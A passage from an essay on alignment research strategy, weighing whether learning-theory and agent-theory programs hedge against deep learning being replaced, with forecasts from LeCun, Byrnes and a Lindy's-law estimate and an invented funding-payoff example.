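Simon and colleagues think developmental interpretability has the same goal as learning mechanics but uses different tools. The two differ in how much they depend on the paradigm. Simon and colleagues include a gradient-based update rule in their description of a deep learning system, whereas Watanabe's theorems contain no such rule. If learning mechanics succeeds, it could be extremely valuable under the present paradigm, but it is not designed as a hedge against a new one.

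### Will the paradigm last?

The best evidence that deep learning will last is that it keeps solving problems people thought were beyond it. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge announced in November 2026 that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Elon Musk said this showed that superintelligence had arrived. The announcement doesn't establish that the proof is correct, and Claude didn't work alone, but several years earlier few people would have expected even this much from a language model.

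Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI still can't drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours, even though companies have billions of hours of training data. Others objected that a 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's comparison is good evidence that people learn from less data, but weaker evidence about what language models will eventually be able to do, since a system that needs more data can still learn the same skills.

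*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. He has founded a company, AMI Labs, to pursue an alternative. In October, he said the next breakthrough would come from "world models", systems that learn physical laws and predict the results of actions (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He thinks predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but less well for the physical world. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, whereas the critic Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. LeCun is therefore not necessarily predicting that neural networks or gradient descent will disappear.

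The essay also estimates how soon a new idea might arrive. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which says that a wait will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If T years have passed since the last comparable advance, one simple version gives the chance of another within t years as

t / (T + t).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years. Modern deep learning was 16 years old by the essay's count, which gives a 25 percent chance of something as important within a little over five years. Over ten years, the chances are 53 percent for an advance as important as the transformer and 38 percent for one as important as deep learning. Each estimate rests on a single past interval, so it is only slightly better than a guess. An advance as important as deep learning might also extend it without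 replacing gradient descent. According to the essay, AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning.

Byrnes expects a much sharper break. He doesn't think language models will ever reach superintelligence, no matter what data, further training or supporting software they get. He predicts "brain-like AGI", which would use a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a largely uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with essentially the same kind of brain invented farming, science and computers, though evolution hadn't prepared them for any of these. He contrasts this with AI systems that need human help to carry out ambitious projects, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars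 in yearly revenue.

The cortex proves that some algorithm can do these things, but not that large language models can't, and Byrnes says he isn't arguing for that claim in the essay. Elsewhere he makes a more specific argument about learning. Suppose a company trained a language model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then gave it textbooks on the subject. Byrnes predicts that the model could not use them to make further progress, because its weights no longer change and it has to make sense of the unfamiliar concepts in a limited number of steps each time it produces a word. A person would learn them gradually over weeks or months. Others replied that a model can write explanations for itself and build on them, or that developers could periodically retrain it on its own conclusions. Nobody has run the experiment. If periodic retraining were enough, the paradigm would survive,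 because the solution would be more gradient descent.

Byrnes and the Astral Codex Ten essay both say that AGI may require a new idea, but they differ on what would follow. The essay predicts that companies would apply their existing computing power to the new idea, and that progress would continue at about the old rate from wherever language models stopped. Byrnes guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train human-level AI from scratch. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and he thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

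This disagreement matters as much for the alignment programs as the probability of a paradigm change does. In the essay's scenario, researchers could adapt their instruments to the new systems and repeat their experiments. In Byrnes's scenario, they would have almost no time for that, and only work finished beforehand would help. He wants alignment research to begin well ahead of time, but on brain-like AI in particular. Anyone who thinks they know what the next paradigm will be could also specialize in it.

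### An example with invented payoffs

Suppose a funder can choose between three programs. One specializes in deep learning, one is pure agent theory, and one is a hybrid that tries to be useful in both cases. Let p be the probability that the paradigm changes. The payoffs are invented:

| Where the money goes | Paradigm continues | Paradigm changes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning specialist | 10 | 2 | 10 − 8p |
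| Hybrid | 3 | 6 | 3 + 3p |
| Pure agent theory | 0 | 8 | 8p |
| Half to each specialist | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The deep learning specialist has the highest expected value when p, the chance that the paradigm changes, is below 0.625, and pure agent theory has the highest when p is above it. The hybrid is never the best choice. It comes closest at p = 0.625, where it is worth 4.875 and each specialist is worth 5. Lindy's law gives a 38 percent chance of a change within ten years, and at that p the deep learning specialist is worth 6.9, the hybrid 4.2 and agent theory 3.1.

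A cautious funder wouldn't prefer the hybrid either, because it guarantees a payoff of only 3, while an even split between the specialists guarantees 5. A funder who cares more about a change of paradigm could give a third of the money to deep learning and two thirds to agent theory. This would pay 3.3 if the paradigm continued and 6 if it changed, at least as much as the hybrid in both cases.

These results depend on the assumptions that twice the money produces twice the value, that the programs don't help one another, and that the hybrid is fairly weak under the present paradigm. Changing any of them can make the hybrid worth funding.

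The first case is diminishing returns, where a program with a share x of the budget produces √x times its full payoff. At p = 0.5, the best division gives about 50 percent to deep learning, 28 percent to the hybrid and 22 percent to agent theory. This division has an expected value of 8.5, compared with 7.2 for the best division without the hybrid. The first researchers in a neglected program accomplish more than additional researchers in a crowded one, even if the neglected program would be a poor use of the whole budget.

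Shared insights have a similar effect. With returns again proportional to money, an equal three-way split is worth 4.3 if the paradigm continues and 5.3 if it changes. If people in the hybrid program carry ideas between the specialists and make each of them 25 percent more productive, those values rise to 5.2 and 6.2, which beats the even split between specialists in both cases. The two splits break even at a 20 percent increase. Sharing ideas this way is a possible benefit of putting the programs in one organization, as Resolution has done, though nobody has measured it.

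The hybrid may also be worth more than 3 and 6. If it were worth 5 and 6, it would have the highest expected value for any *p* between about 0.56 and 0.71, and it would guarantee as much as the even split. A hybrid worth *a* if the paradigm continues has to be worth more than 8 − 0.6*a* if it changes, or some division between these two specialists will do at least as well. Computational mechanics could plausibly meet this condition, because the same calculation works on present networks and holds for any ideal predictor. But no one knows how much it would be worth in either case, and showing that a theory applies in both doesn't show that it is worth much in either.

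### Hedge, abandonment or neither

The best argument that the programs hedge the original bet is that much of their mathematics would remain relevant to other kinds of learner, since most of the central theorems don't mention neural networks. Researchers can also test some of it now, and computational mechanics has begun to build the kind of track record that Dewey found missing in 2017. A theory that failed on today's most capable learners would be hard to trust for their successors. If those successors are also neural networks, as *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts, some of the more specific results may carry over too.

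The opposing case is that the parts of this work that would survive a new paradigm aren't the parts that make it valuable. Watanabe's theorems would outlast deep learning, but the measurements and retraining that alignment researchers want from SLT might not. Similarly, researchers might still be able to calculate belief states but be unable to find them inside the new system. The work on deep learning also leaves out much of the original subject. Finding out how a transformer learns induction doesn't explain how an agent could trust a more intelligent successor, or how to design a system that doesn't resist correction. Someone who moves from those problems to studying networks has given up the bet, even if their work is still mathematical in style. Kosoy hasn't done this, but her program has so little contact with deep learning that it remains close to the original bet.

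One can also reject the question by arguing that agent theory was never tied to a paradigm. Soares and Fallenstein meant theirs to cover almost any advanced AI, including neural networks. Kosoy and Wentworth both defend their programs partly by arguing that a theory of agents must also describe humans, who will be the same under any paradigm. If they are right, agent theory might be worth 4 whether or not the paradigm changes, and its expected value would then be 4 for any p. A critic who gives it 0 and 8 could agree with them about the future of deep learning but would disagree about whether a general theory can be specific enough to help with a neural network.

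This is a good answer for the theorems, but it doesn't cover the decisions people made about them. Funders and researchers who, like Dewey and MIRI, value the work partly for its use under a different paradigm have to estimate p, even if the theory makes no prediction about it.
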